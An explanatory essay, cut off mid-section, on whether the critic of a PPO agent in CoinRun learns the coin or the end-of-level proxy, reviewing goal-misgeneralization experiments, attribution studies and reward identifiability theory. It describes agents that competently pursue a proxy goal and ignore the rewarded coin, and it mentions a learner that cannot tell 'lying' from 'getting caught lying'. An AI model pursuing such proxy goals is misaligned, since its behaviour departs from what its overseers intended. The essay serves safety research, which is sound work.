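# Does a critic learn the true reward feature when a proxy always coincides with it?

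## What is a critic, and when do the coin and the end of the level coincide?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many methods use two neural networks, or two parts of one, called the actor and the critic. The actor (or policy) chooses the actions. The critic (or value network) estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training procedure uses this estimate to determine whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected.

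In CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use as a test bed, the agent earns its only reward by touching a coin, which in ordinary levels is always at the far right-hand end. The coin is the true reward feature because the reward depends on it. Being at the end of the level is a proxy, which accompanies the reward but doesn't cause it. One critic might respond to the coin and another to the end of the level, and both would give the same correct estimates on every ordinary level. It isn't obvious which of the two features a critic will learn to use in training.

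### Return and value

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. The agent receives an observation, which may include only part of the state, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory page on key concepts in reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$, the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on. Most methods discount later rewards, so a reward $l$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^l$ of its size, with $\gamma$ a little below 1.

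The value of a state is the return to expect from it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the discounted version as

$$V^{\pi,\gamma}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{l}\, r_{t+l}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the expectation averages over everything that may happen while the agent follows it. The superscript $\pi$ is easy to overlook. This is on-policy value, the return if the agent goes on behaving as it does now, and it can be far below what a better player would get from the same position.

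CoinRun makes the sum very short. Touching the coin pays 10 and nothing else pays anything, so at most one term differs from zero. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in $l$ steps, the value is $10\gamma^l$. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), whose *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the main experimental work on this case, set $\gamma$ to 0.999. A coin 50 steps away is then worth about 9.5, and a coin 500 steps away about 6.1. A one-in-five chance of dying on the way takes a fifth off either figure. (They also normalised the rewards during training, so the raw outputs of their critic lie on a different scale.)

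### How PPO trains the critic

No one knows the true values in advance, so the critic has to learn them from play. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO works in rounds:

1. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps in many copies of the environment.
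2. The algorithm computes a target value for every state along the way, and a score for every action.
3. It adjusts actor and critic by gradient descent, passing over the same data a few times.
4. It discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

Each round of CoinRun training ran 256 copies of the game for 256 steps, producing about 65,000 states. The full 200 million steps took roughly 3,000 rounds.

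The critic's part of this is ordinary regression. Its loss on a state is the squared error

$$L^{VF}_t = \left(V_\phi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Some implementations clip this loss, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes, but the idea stays the same: move the output towards the target.

Where does the target come from? The simplest choice is the observed return. One waits for the episode to end and adds up the discounted rewards that followed $s_t$. This is honest but noisy, since from the same position the agent may reach the coin on one attempt and hit a buzzsaw on the next. The alternative is to bootstrap, which means using the critic's own estimate of a later state in place of the rewards that would follow it. With one step of real experience the target becomes $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the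 distance between that target and the current output is the temporal-difference residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the character is one step from the coin and the critic outputs 9. The character touches the coin and earns 10 points, and the episode ends, so there is no future reward to add. The residual is $10 + 0 - 9 = 1$, and the critic's output for that state should go up. For the state one step earlier, the one-step target is only $0.999 \times 9 \approx 8.99$, because it uses the old estimate. That target rises in a later round, after the critic has corrected the state next to the coin, so value spreads backwards from the reward one state at a time.

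Practical targets mix the two approaches. Schulman and colleagues give the formula in their 2015 paper:

$$V_t^{\text{targ}} = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step target, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the observed return. Schulman and colleagues noticed no difference in performance between a mixed target and the full return on simulated walking robots. PPO normally computes its targets with the same method, generalized advantage estimation, as *ULTHO* (2025), a paper on tuning reinforcement learning, describes. With the CoinRun setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, an error of one point when the agent touches the coin shifts the target of a state 20 steps earlier by about 0.35, and of a state 50 steps earlier by 0.07. The rest of the error has to reach those states through the critic's own estimates. Whatever the value of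 $\lambda$, bootstrapping is unavoidable when the 256 steps of a round run out in mid-level, because the critic's output for the last state has to stand in for the rest of the episode.

The actor learns from the same residuals. Their weighted sum,

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

estimates the advantage of an action, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO's particular contribution is a brake on these changes. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The actor maximises

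$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

so that with $\epsilon = 0.2$ it gains nothing by pushing the ratio more than 20 per cent past 1 in the favourable direction.

The critic takes no part in choosing actions, so deleting it after training would not change how the CoinRun agent plays. But Langosco and colleagues put the actor and the critic on top of one shared convolutional network (the part that processes the picture), so both losses shape the visual features inside it.

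### CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, and elsewhere

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how agents cope with levels outside their training set. A program generates each level from a random seed. The character starts on the far left, and the coin is on the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The episode ends when the character touches the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level.

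The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel picture centred on the character, so in a long level neither the coin nor the end wall comes into view until late. The game later became part of Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agents work from single frames. The agent of Langosco and colleagues did too, and it had no memory, so its critic had to estimate the return from one picture at a time. Early in a level the critic could use the terrain and hazards in view, and near the end it could use the coin, the wall next to it, or both.

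Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place by the right-hand wall, then tested it on levels with the coin at a random spot within reach. With so many training levels, rote learning is an unlikely explanation for how the agent behaved in the tests. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a network of the same family on 100 levels, it solved 99 per cent of those but only 67 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, it solved about 98 per cent of both. An agent trained on 100,000 levels should therefore handle new levels well, as long as they differ from the training levels only in the ways those levels differ from each other.

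Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express the coincidence as two reward functions. One, $R$, pays when the agent first gets the coin. The other, $R'$, pays when it first gets to the right-hand end of the level. On the training levels the two pay at the same moments whatever the agent does. If they also pay the same amount, the returns agree, and so do the values:

$$V^{\pi}_{R}(s) = V^{\pi}_{R'}(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every training state } s$$

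For a critic, this correlation is perfect because the true feature and the proxy predict the same return in every training state. Moving the coin breaks this equality. If a character is one step from the end wall and the coin is back near the start, the state has a value of almost 10 under $R'$, but zero under $R$ unless the agent turns around.

The trained agent does not, as a rule, turn round. Langosco and colleagues report that on the test levels it "generally ignores the coin completely" and carries on to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied the same effect in *Goal Misgeneralization*. On the companion page, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, their videos of a CoinRun agent show it still dodging monsters and obstacles on its way to the end, after which the clock runs out with no reward. (The page labels these clips as cherry-picked and links to random ones.)

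"Completely" is a little strong, because the agent may be drawn slightly towards the coin, though not nearly enough to go and fetch it. An agent that runs right will often run into the coin by accident. The retrained agent of Armstrong and colleagues got the coin in 59.13 per cent of moved-coin levels, while a crude script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the difference comes from better avoidance of hazards, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy that cannot see the coin, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often.

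This failure is an instance of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues define it as getting low reward while appearing to pursue a different reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but not that its network represent a goal. They trace misgeneralization in general to the fact that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training but behave differently at test. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a network and its training favour one of several functions that fit the data equally well.

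All of this concerns behaviour, which the actor determines. An agent that runs past coins might have a critic whose output jumps whenever a coin appears, or one whose output doesn't change. Finding out which requires examining the critic itself.

### What "the critic learned the coin" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and a critic can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

**Fit** means that the critic's outputs match the returns on the training levels. The loss measures fit, but this is the weakest reading of "learn", because a critic that responds only to the end wall fits just as well.

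The critic **depends** on the coin if its output changes when the coin changes and everything else in the picture stays the same. We can measure this by $V_\phi(x) - V_\phi(x^{-})$, where $x$ is a picture with a coin and $x^{-}$ is the same picture with the coin painted out. Near the end of an ordinary level, removing the coin should lower the output from nearly 10 to nearly 0 if the critic uses only the coin, and should not change it if the critic uses only the wall. A network can give weight to both, so dependence is a matter of degree. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on their critic, using images with and without a visible coin.

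The network **represents** the coin if a researcher could recover from its internal activations whether there is one in the picture. This is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the early layers of an image network keep much of the picture, including the coin, and the shared layers in CoinRun may hold features that the actor uses and the critic does not. The information can therefore be present without affecting the critic's value estimate.

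The question is mainly about dependence, or whether the critic's output changes with the coin. The actor's training uses nothing from the critic except its output, so a coin that leaves the output unchanged can't affect the advantage estimates through the critic. Dependence is also the reading under which a critic that relies on the coin would differ measurably from one that relies on the wall.

A critic estimates on-policy value, and this agent runs past most coins that are out of its way. Even a perfectly accurate critic would therefore assign little value to a coin on a ledge in mid-level, because the agent isn't going to collect it. The end of the level gives a cleaner comparison because the agent would run into a coin there, so removing the coin removes the return.

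## Does the training loss favour the coin over the end of the level?

The training loss does not favour the coin over the end of the level, as long as the coin is always at the end. This follows from a few lines of algebra for any loss that depends only on the critic's outputs in training states. The premise is less certain, because the network receives pictures, and the coin and the end of the level don't coincide perfectly in every picture.

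### Two critics with the same loss

Take two critics, $V_A$ and $V_B$, that respond to different features but give the same output in every state that occurs in training.

1. If the target is the observed return, it depends only on the environment and the policy, so both critics make the same error.
2. If the algorithm bootstraps, the target contains the critic's output for a later state. That state also occurs in training, so the two outputs agree there too:

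$$r_t + \gamma V_A(s_{t+1}) - V_A(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V_B(s_{t+1}) - V_B(s_t)$$

3. PPO builds its mixed targets and its advantage estimates out of these residuals. Both therefore agree for any setting of $\lambda$.
4. More levels from the same generator only add states in which the two critics agree.

Equal losses don't imply equal gradients. The gradient also depends on how the output changes with the weights, and this can differ between two networks whose outputs are identical. While the critic is still learning, that difference can carry it towards one feature or the other, and which way it goes depends on the network and the optimiser. But once either critic predicts the expected return correctly in every training state, its errors average out to zero, and so does its gradient. Training then has no systematic tendency to turn one critic into the other. (A penalty on large weights would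 break the tie, though in favour of whichever critic has the smaller weights.)

Testing on fresh levels from the same generator doesn't help either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Their simplest illustration is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The critic's case looks similar. Suppose its output is $w_1 f_{\text{coin}} + w_2 f_{\text{end}}$, where both features equal the correct value on every training level. Training then fixes the sum $w_1 + w_2$ at 1 but doesn't determine the individual weights.

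### A corridor of ten cells

Suppose an agent walks to the right along a corridor of ten cells. Entering the coin's cell pays 10 and ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. In training the coin is always in cell 10. An agent $d$ steps from the coin collects the reward on its $d$-th step, so its value is

$$V = 10 \times 0.9^{\,d-1}$$

One critic uses the distance to the coin as $d$, and the other uses the distance to the end of the corridor. The two distances are equal in training. The table shows the critics' outputs for the first four cells, with the coin in its usual place and then in cell 5.

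| Agent in cell | Coin in cell 10, both critics | Coin in cell 5, distance to coin | Coin in cell 5, distance to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

With the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 5, the outputs are 9.0 and 5.3. The first is correct because the agent will enter cell 5 in two steps.

The residuals in this corridor show that a critic's outputs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. With the coin in cell 5, the end-based critic's residual for the step from cell 3 to cell 4 is $0.9 \times 5.90 - 5.31$, which is zero up to rounding, even though its outputs are all too low. The first substantial residual comes when the agent touches the coin. It is $10 + 0 - 5.9 = 4.1$, which never occurs in an ordinary level.

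Any weighted average of these two candidates fits the training levels equally well, and an equal split would give about 7.2 in cell 3. "Distance to the coin" also covers more than one function. If the agent is in cell 7 and the coin is behind it in cell 5, a critic that measures distance in either direction outputs 9.0, but the on-policy value is 0 because this agent only ever walks right. The agent is never to the right of the coin in training, so "a coin is near" and "a coin is near and ahead" fit the data equally well, and a critic that depends entirely on the coin could still be badly wrong once the coin moves.

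### Does bootstrapping add a constraint?

Bootstrapping might seem to solve this problem, because it trains the value of each state to match the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This condition is the Bellman equation, and only the true value function satisfies it in every state.

Real data never include every state. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that if relevant transitions are missing, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the remaining data. Its example has two states and no reward anywhere, so every true value is zero. The data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If a critic assigns any value $C$ to the first state and $C/\gamma$ to the second, the equation holds exactly on that transition, but the first state's value is wrong by $C$.

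They also derive an exact relation between the two kinds of error. Write $\epsilon$ for the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the equation, and $\Delta$ for the value error, the distance from the true value. For an action $a$ in a state $s$,

$$\Delta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s',a') \sim d^{\pi}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\epsilon(s',a')\right]$$

where $d^{\pi}$ weights the states and actions that the policy would go through from there, with later ones counting for less. Apply this to a level with a moved coin. The coin doesn't return to its usual place during play, so every later state in that level also has a moved coin. All the Bellman errors on the right-hand side therefore come from states that training never includes. The critic could bring every error on the ordinary levels to zero, and its error on the moved-coin level could still be anything.

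If anything, bootstrapping constrains the critic less than observed returns do. In the two-state example, an observed return would have given the first state its correct value, zero. This difference is smaller in PPO, where the policy generates its own data and nearly every next state gets its own target, but it doesn't disappear. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on a million transitions from the policy under evaluation. The method that minimised Bellman error most directly reached the lowest Bellman error, but its values were not the most accurate. A low temporal-difference loss is therefore imperfect evidence of accuracy even in familiar states, and it is no evidence of accuracy in levels where the coin has been moved.

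### Is the correlation ever perfect in pixels?

Langosco and colleagues describe moving right as perfectly correlated with getting the coin on the training levels. That is a fair description of the levels, but the critic receives only a partial view at a time, and some frames may show one feature without the other. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many such frames there are, so the argument below is based on the rules of the game.

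A character can touch the end wall without having touched the coin only by jumping over the coin and hitting the wall above it, if the level leaves room for the jump. The coin stands next to the wall, so a character running along the ground reaches the coin first, and the episode ends before it can touch the wall. If a character did make the jump, the two reward functions of Armstrong and colleagues, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the end, would give reward at slightly different times.

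The difference in value is tiny. If the character needs ten more steps to come down on the coin, a discount of 0.999 takes 0.1 off a return of 10, whereas individual returns have a standard deviation of about 4 in a state with a one-in-five chance of dying. The noise would average out over millions of frames, so a small signal would remain. But a critic that relies on the wall could pick it up too, by combining the wall with the character's height above the ground. A single frame also doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling, because the Procgen version of CoinRun no longer paints velocity onto the picture, as Cobbe and colleagues note.

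Even in the last frames before contact, when the coin is in plain view, the training loss doesn't favour it over the wall. The wall is in view too, and if the coin always stands at the same distance from it, the distance to the coin is the distance to the wall minus a constant. A critic can compute the remaining number of steps from either distance.

Partial visibility matters more, and it can favour either feature. The coin is to the left of the end wall, so it should come into view slightly earlier as the character runs right. In those few frames the coin is the better predictor, unless the terrain already shows that the end is near. The wall can be the better predictor if the picture cuts off part of the level's height. When the character is far above or below the coin, the frame may then show the wall but not the coin. The return is still high, because the coin is always at the end of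 the level and the agent is about to collect it. A critic that raised its output only when the coin was visible would predict too low a return, and the loss would push it towards using the wall.

These frames blur a distinction that D'Amour and colleagues make between two kinds of failure. In an underspecified problem, some predictor that uses the right feature does as well as any other, but the data lack the combinations of features that would distinguish it from the rest. In a structural failure, the best predictor on the training data has to use the wrong feature. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink could carry information that was missing from the rest of the image, so ignoring it would have reduced accuracy. CoinRun is mostly underspecified, but a frame that shows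 the end of the level and not the coin resembles the ink case. The best possible critic for single frames would give the end of the level some weight, even if it had also learned that the coin gives the reward.

The training loss can favour using the coin if the critic mistakes other walls for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues mention a tall, left-facing wall as another feature their agent might have been heading for. If similar walls also stand in mid-level, a critic that treats every such wall as the end will overestimate the value there. If the agent still had a one-in-five chance of dying, the estimate would be about 2 points too high. Training corrects errors of that size, and it could do so by adding the coin to the features that raise the critic's output. A sharper detector for the end wall would work equally well.

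So the correlation is probably not perfect frame by frame. But ordinary levels never show the end of the level with no coin there and a return of zero, which is the combination that would separate the two features cleanly.

### Can the reward be read back out of the values?

An obvious objection is that the end of the level never paid anything. The critic trains on the actual rewards, so it ought to have learned what they are for. There is a real theorem behind this hope, and it concerns the Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the expected reward:

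$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')\right] = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a policy's Q-function determines the reward almost completely. Only two kinds of change to the reward leave the Q-function the same. One can shift reward between an action's possible next states as long as the average stays the same, and one can assign any reward to transitions that can't happen. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for imitation learning, relies on a similar one-to-one correspondence between rewards and a variant called the soft Q-function. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) computes $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ on transitions from a dataset, clips and normalises the results, and trains a reward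 network to fit them.

The theorem assumes a correct Q-function in every state, but training supplies correct values only for the states the agent visits. In the corridor, with the coin in cell 10, the subtraction gives the same answer for both critics: zero for every step up to cell 9, and 10 for the step into cell 10. These are the true rewards for every transition the agent has made, but we can't tell from them whether the 10 was for the coin or for the last cell. If the coin is moved to cell 5 and the agent steps onto it from cell 4, the episode ends, so there is no later value to subtract. The coin-based critic then implies a reward of 10, and the end-based critic implies 5.9, which the game never gives. Both figures are extrapolations, and they are no more reliable than the Q-values used to compute them.

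Examining the end-based critic's values alone would not show that it is wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how policies depend on rewards, uses the same inversion to show that any continuous Q-function is the exact optimal Q-function for some reward. A critic that has learned the proxy can therefore be exactly right for a reward given at the end of the level. Finding the mistake requires comparing the critic's outputs with the rewards the game gives when the coin is elsewhere.

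We can learn even less from the CoinRun critic, because it estimates the value of states rather than of individual actions. Subtracting one state's value from another gives at best the average reward over the actions the policy might take next.

A second theorem by Skalse and colleagues closely fits the CoinRun case. It shows that even the exact return of every trajectory possible from the starting states, which is far more information than any CoinRun agent gets, places no constraint on the reward for unreachable transitions. A level with the coin in the middle is unreachable in this sense because no sequence of actions on an ordinary level leads to one. The returns also leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping, in which extra rewards and penalties cancel over a whole trajectory, but this ambiguity doesn't apply to PPO because it receives the reward for each step separately. Skalse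 and colleagues add that if a learned reward is transferred to an environment with very different reachable states, it will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

### Older versions of the problem

Researchers first met this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ gives a reward, or perhaps another square, $y$, gives a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The agent would behave the same way in that grid in either case. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. They separate it from representational unidentifiability, which arises because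 doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. A critic largely avoids the representational kind because it fits actual numbers, but the experimental kind still applies in full.

Amin and Singh's remedy is to move the walls and watch the agent again. One new layout shows that $y$ gives reward. In another, the agent heads for $y$ when $y is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11. If the experimenter can rearrange the environment freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states (and of the precision required), though they concede that this much control is unrealistic. Moving the coin is the same kind of experiment, but its effect depends on when it is done. Amin and Singh's agent has a fixed reward function, which the new layouts reveal. Showing a finished critic a moved coin likewise reveals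 how it extrapolates, whereas putting moved coins into the training levels changes what the critic learns.

Byrnes (2022, revised 2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, applies the ambiguity directly to a learned value function. He argues that many value functions agree with the whole history of rewards, and each generalises to new situations in its own way. For example, if every penalised lie was also detected, the learner can't determine from the history of penalties alone whether they were for lying or for getting caught lying. He also argues that a system can assign credit only to concepts it already has. In CoinRun terms, a network that has not yet formed a feature for the coin can't attach value to it, however many coins the agent touches. Byrnes has in mind a future system that uses its value function to judge its own plans, so a mistaken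 value function would affect what it does. The argument about ambiguity also applies to a PPO critic, but the critic has no such role after training, so his worries about the consequences transfer less easily.

The proposal closest to the CoinRun experiment is in Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). Under the name "objective unidentifiability", he suggested training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives lead to different behaviour. He wanted to know which proxies models tend to favour, and whether this changes with the model's capacity or inductive bias. He thought the network might need a built-in optimisation procedure for this to work, but Langosco and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network that clearly and competently pursued a proxy. Hubinger also asked, without answering, whether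 having only a Q-function would help to tell objectives apart. By the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, it would help wherever the Q-function is known to be correct, which excludes the levels where the coin has been moved.

Training can produce a consistent outcome even when the loss favours neither feature. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs identical except for the random seed can produce predictors that rely on different shortcuts, but Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several seeds in CoinRun. Something other than the reward seems to consistently push the actor towards one feature. The critic has its own output layers and loss, so it may not have learned the same feature.

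## What did the critic of a trained CoinRun agent respond to?

The critic responded to the end of the level. Its output was much higher there than earlier, and the researchers detected no difference in output between images with a coin and images without one. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one group. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described only how the agents behaved, and the 2022 version, by Langosco and colleagues, added measurements of the critic.

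### Images with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average outputs. The average was much higher at the end of the level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They put a bootstrapped interval around each average to show how far chance could have moved it. (This is bootstrapping in the statistical sense, which has nothing to do with bootstrapped targets. One redraws the sample many times at random and sees how much the average varies.)

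This is the most direct evidence there is, because it measures the critic's output itself. It counts against two kinds of critic. The first recognises the end of the level only by the coin. It would treat an image of the end without a coin like any other image without one, so its output would fall to about the mid-level average. The output wouldn't necessarily fall to zero, since in training an image without a coin usually meant that the coin was still to come. The second kind gives a high output for either the coin or the wall. Removing the coin at the end wouldn't affect its output, but adding a coin in mid-level would raise it towards the end-of-level average. Either change would have been about as large as the gap in output between the end and the earlier stages, which was easy to see.

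A small coin effect could have gone undetected. If the 950 images were split evenly between three stages and half the images from each stage showed a coin, each average would cover about 158 images. If the outputs in each set of 158 had a standard deviation of a tenth of the critic's full range, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 per cent of that range, so a coin effect below roughly 2 per cent would be hard to distinguish from noise. Averages can also hide effects that cancel, as when a coin raises the output for some images and lowers it for others.

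So this critic's output did not depend mainly on the coin. But a critic whose output does not respond to the coin may still have learned that coins give reward, because its output also reflects what the agent is going to do.

### Which pixels change the output

The image comparison shows that the stage of the level matters, but not what in the picture gives the stage away. For that, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They used the simplest kind, the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel:

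$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial V_\phi(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

A large $g_{ij}$ means that changing pixel $(i, j)$ slightly would change the output a lot. The gradients were averaged over the colour channels, and each map was divided by its largest absolute entry and then blurred slightly.

The end wall got large attribution both in ordinary levels and in levels where the coin had been moved. The coin, enemies and buzzsaws got large attribution only occasionally. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the end wall appears to be more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. They found the signs of the gradients hard to interpret, since a buzzsaw, which can only harm the agent, sometimes seemed to raise the value. They therefore looked only at absolute size, so the attribution maps don't show whether a coin raises or lowers the value.

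A faint coin on a gradient map is weak evidence that the coin doesn't matter to the critic, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change and deleting a coin is a large one. Suppose a critic's output is $\min(10, 20c)$, where $c$ is the strength with which the network detects a coin. With a coin in plain view, $c = 1$ and the output is capped at 10. A slight change in $c$ doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, but deleting the coin would reduce the output from 10 to 0.

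Each map is also scaled to give its strongest pixel a size of 1, so a bright wall may stand for a large effect in one image and a tiny one in the next. The maps are therefore best at ranking the objects within a single frame. They add to the image comparison by pointing to the wall rather than the terrain before it or the background.

### A wall the agent could run through

In an ordinary level the end wall stops the character, so an agent heading for the wall looks the same as one that only runs right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by letting the agent pass through the wall. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases.

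The agent never stopped at the wall in 114 independent runs, so the true rate of stopping there is below about 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies to further runs of the same kind with this agent, and another training run might produce an agent that behaves differently.

The test shows that the actor and the critic learned different proxies, even though they share their convolutional layers. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", which Koch and colleagues proposed in 2021 because such a policy is simple in terms of actions. The critic's output fits "close to the end wall". If it had only tracked how far right the agent had got, it would have kept rising past the wall.

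The critic has no part in choosing actions, so the result doesn't show that the agent acted against its own values. In training the wall was always solid, so the agent never ran right past the point where the critic's output was highest, and the advantage estimates could not have taught it to stop there. The critic's outputs beyond the wall are also extrapolation, because the images there are unlike anything in training. The test compares the wall with the space behind it, so it doesn't show whether the critic also used the coin.

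### An earlier critic that did respond to coins

An older study of a different CoinRun agent seems to suggest the opposite. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. The trained agent failed only about one level in 200. They then examined which objects its critic used.

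Their method avoids the ceiling problem of plain gradients. Write $A(x)$ for the activations of a hidden layer when the network receives the image $x$, and $F$ for the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is the method of integrated gradients. It turns the activations up gradually from zero to their actual level and adds up the sensitivity along the way. The entries sum exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$, so the method divides the whole output, above a baseline, among the activations. In the example with the ceiling, if we treat $c$ as the only activation, it gives the coin its full 10 points where the plain gradient gives it none.

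A layer has thousands of activations, so Hilton and colleagues grouped its channels with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes many measurements as sums of a few recurring patterns. They analysed the third of five convolutional layers, where the patterns matched objects in the game. One pattern detected coins, and its attribution was usually positive.

They also found an accidental test in a frame where the critic's output, which they read as a discounted probability of finishing the level, jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step. The coin detector had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. The output could have risen by at most five points, so a three-point jump means that something that looked like a coin had a real effect in that frame. But the shape was next to a wall, as every coin in training was, so the jump doesn't show what effect a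 coin would have without a wall beside it.

Hilton and colleagues explain why a positive attribution can't establish what the critic responds to. Suppose the critic's output should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level, with its coin and long wall, comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall. The table shows how each of these critics would respond if the coin and the wall appeared separately.

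| Points for coin, points for wall | Coin and wall together | Wall alone | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3, −1 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 0, 2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The first two critics would both give the coin positive attribution on ordinary levels, but a wall without a coin raises one critic's output and lowers the other's. The averages from Langosco and colleagues resemble the last row.

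A stronger test would be to remove the coin detector from the network. Hilton and colleagues removed the detectors for buzzsaws and for left-moving enemies by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received those patterns. With the buzzsaw pattern removed, the agent lost 12.76 per cent of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37 per cent. The unedited agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible. The edited network therefore still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and a network without its coin detector could still have other ways of detecting coins.

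### Hilton's objections to the first analysis

In 2021 the researchers who ran the CoinRun experiment tested this published network on levels with moved coins. Its actor ignored the coin and ran to the end, as their own agents did. They then applied the attribution tools to those levels and found that the coin generally no longer got positive attribution. No single pattern corresponded to coins any more, and several mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one episode they plotted, the critic's output rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than at any point when a coin did, though they thought it plausible that the coin had some effect.

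Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he raised several objections to the analysis of the critic, most of which no longer apply to the 2022 experiments.

He pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the two grey velocity squares in the top left corner of the picture. The coin detector also responded to one of those squares when the character was moving right at full speed. The test pictures therefore differed from the training pictures in more than the coin's position, and the missing squares might have caused a weaker response to coins. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring a critic they had trained on Procgen levels.

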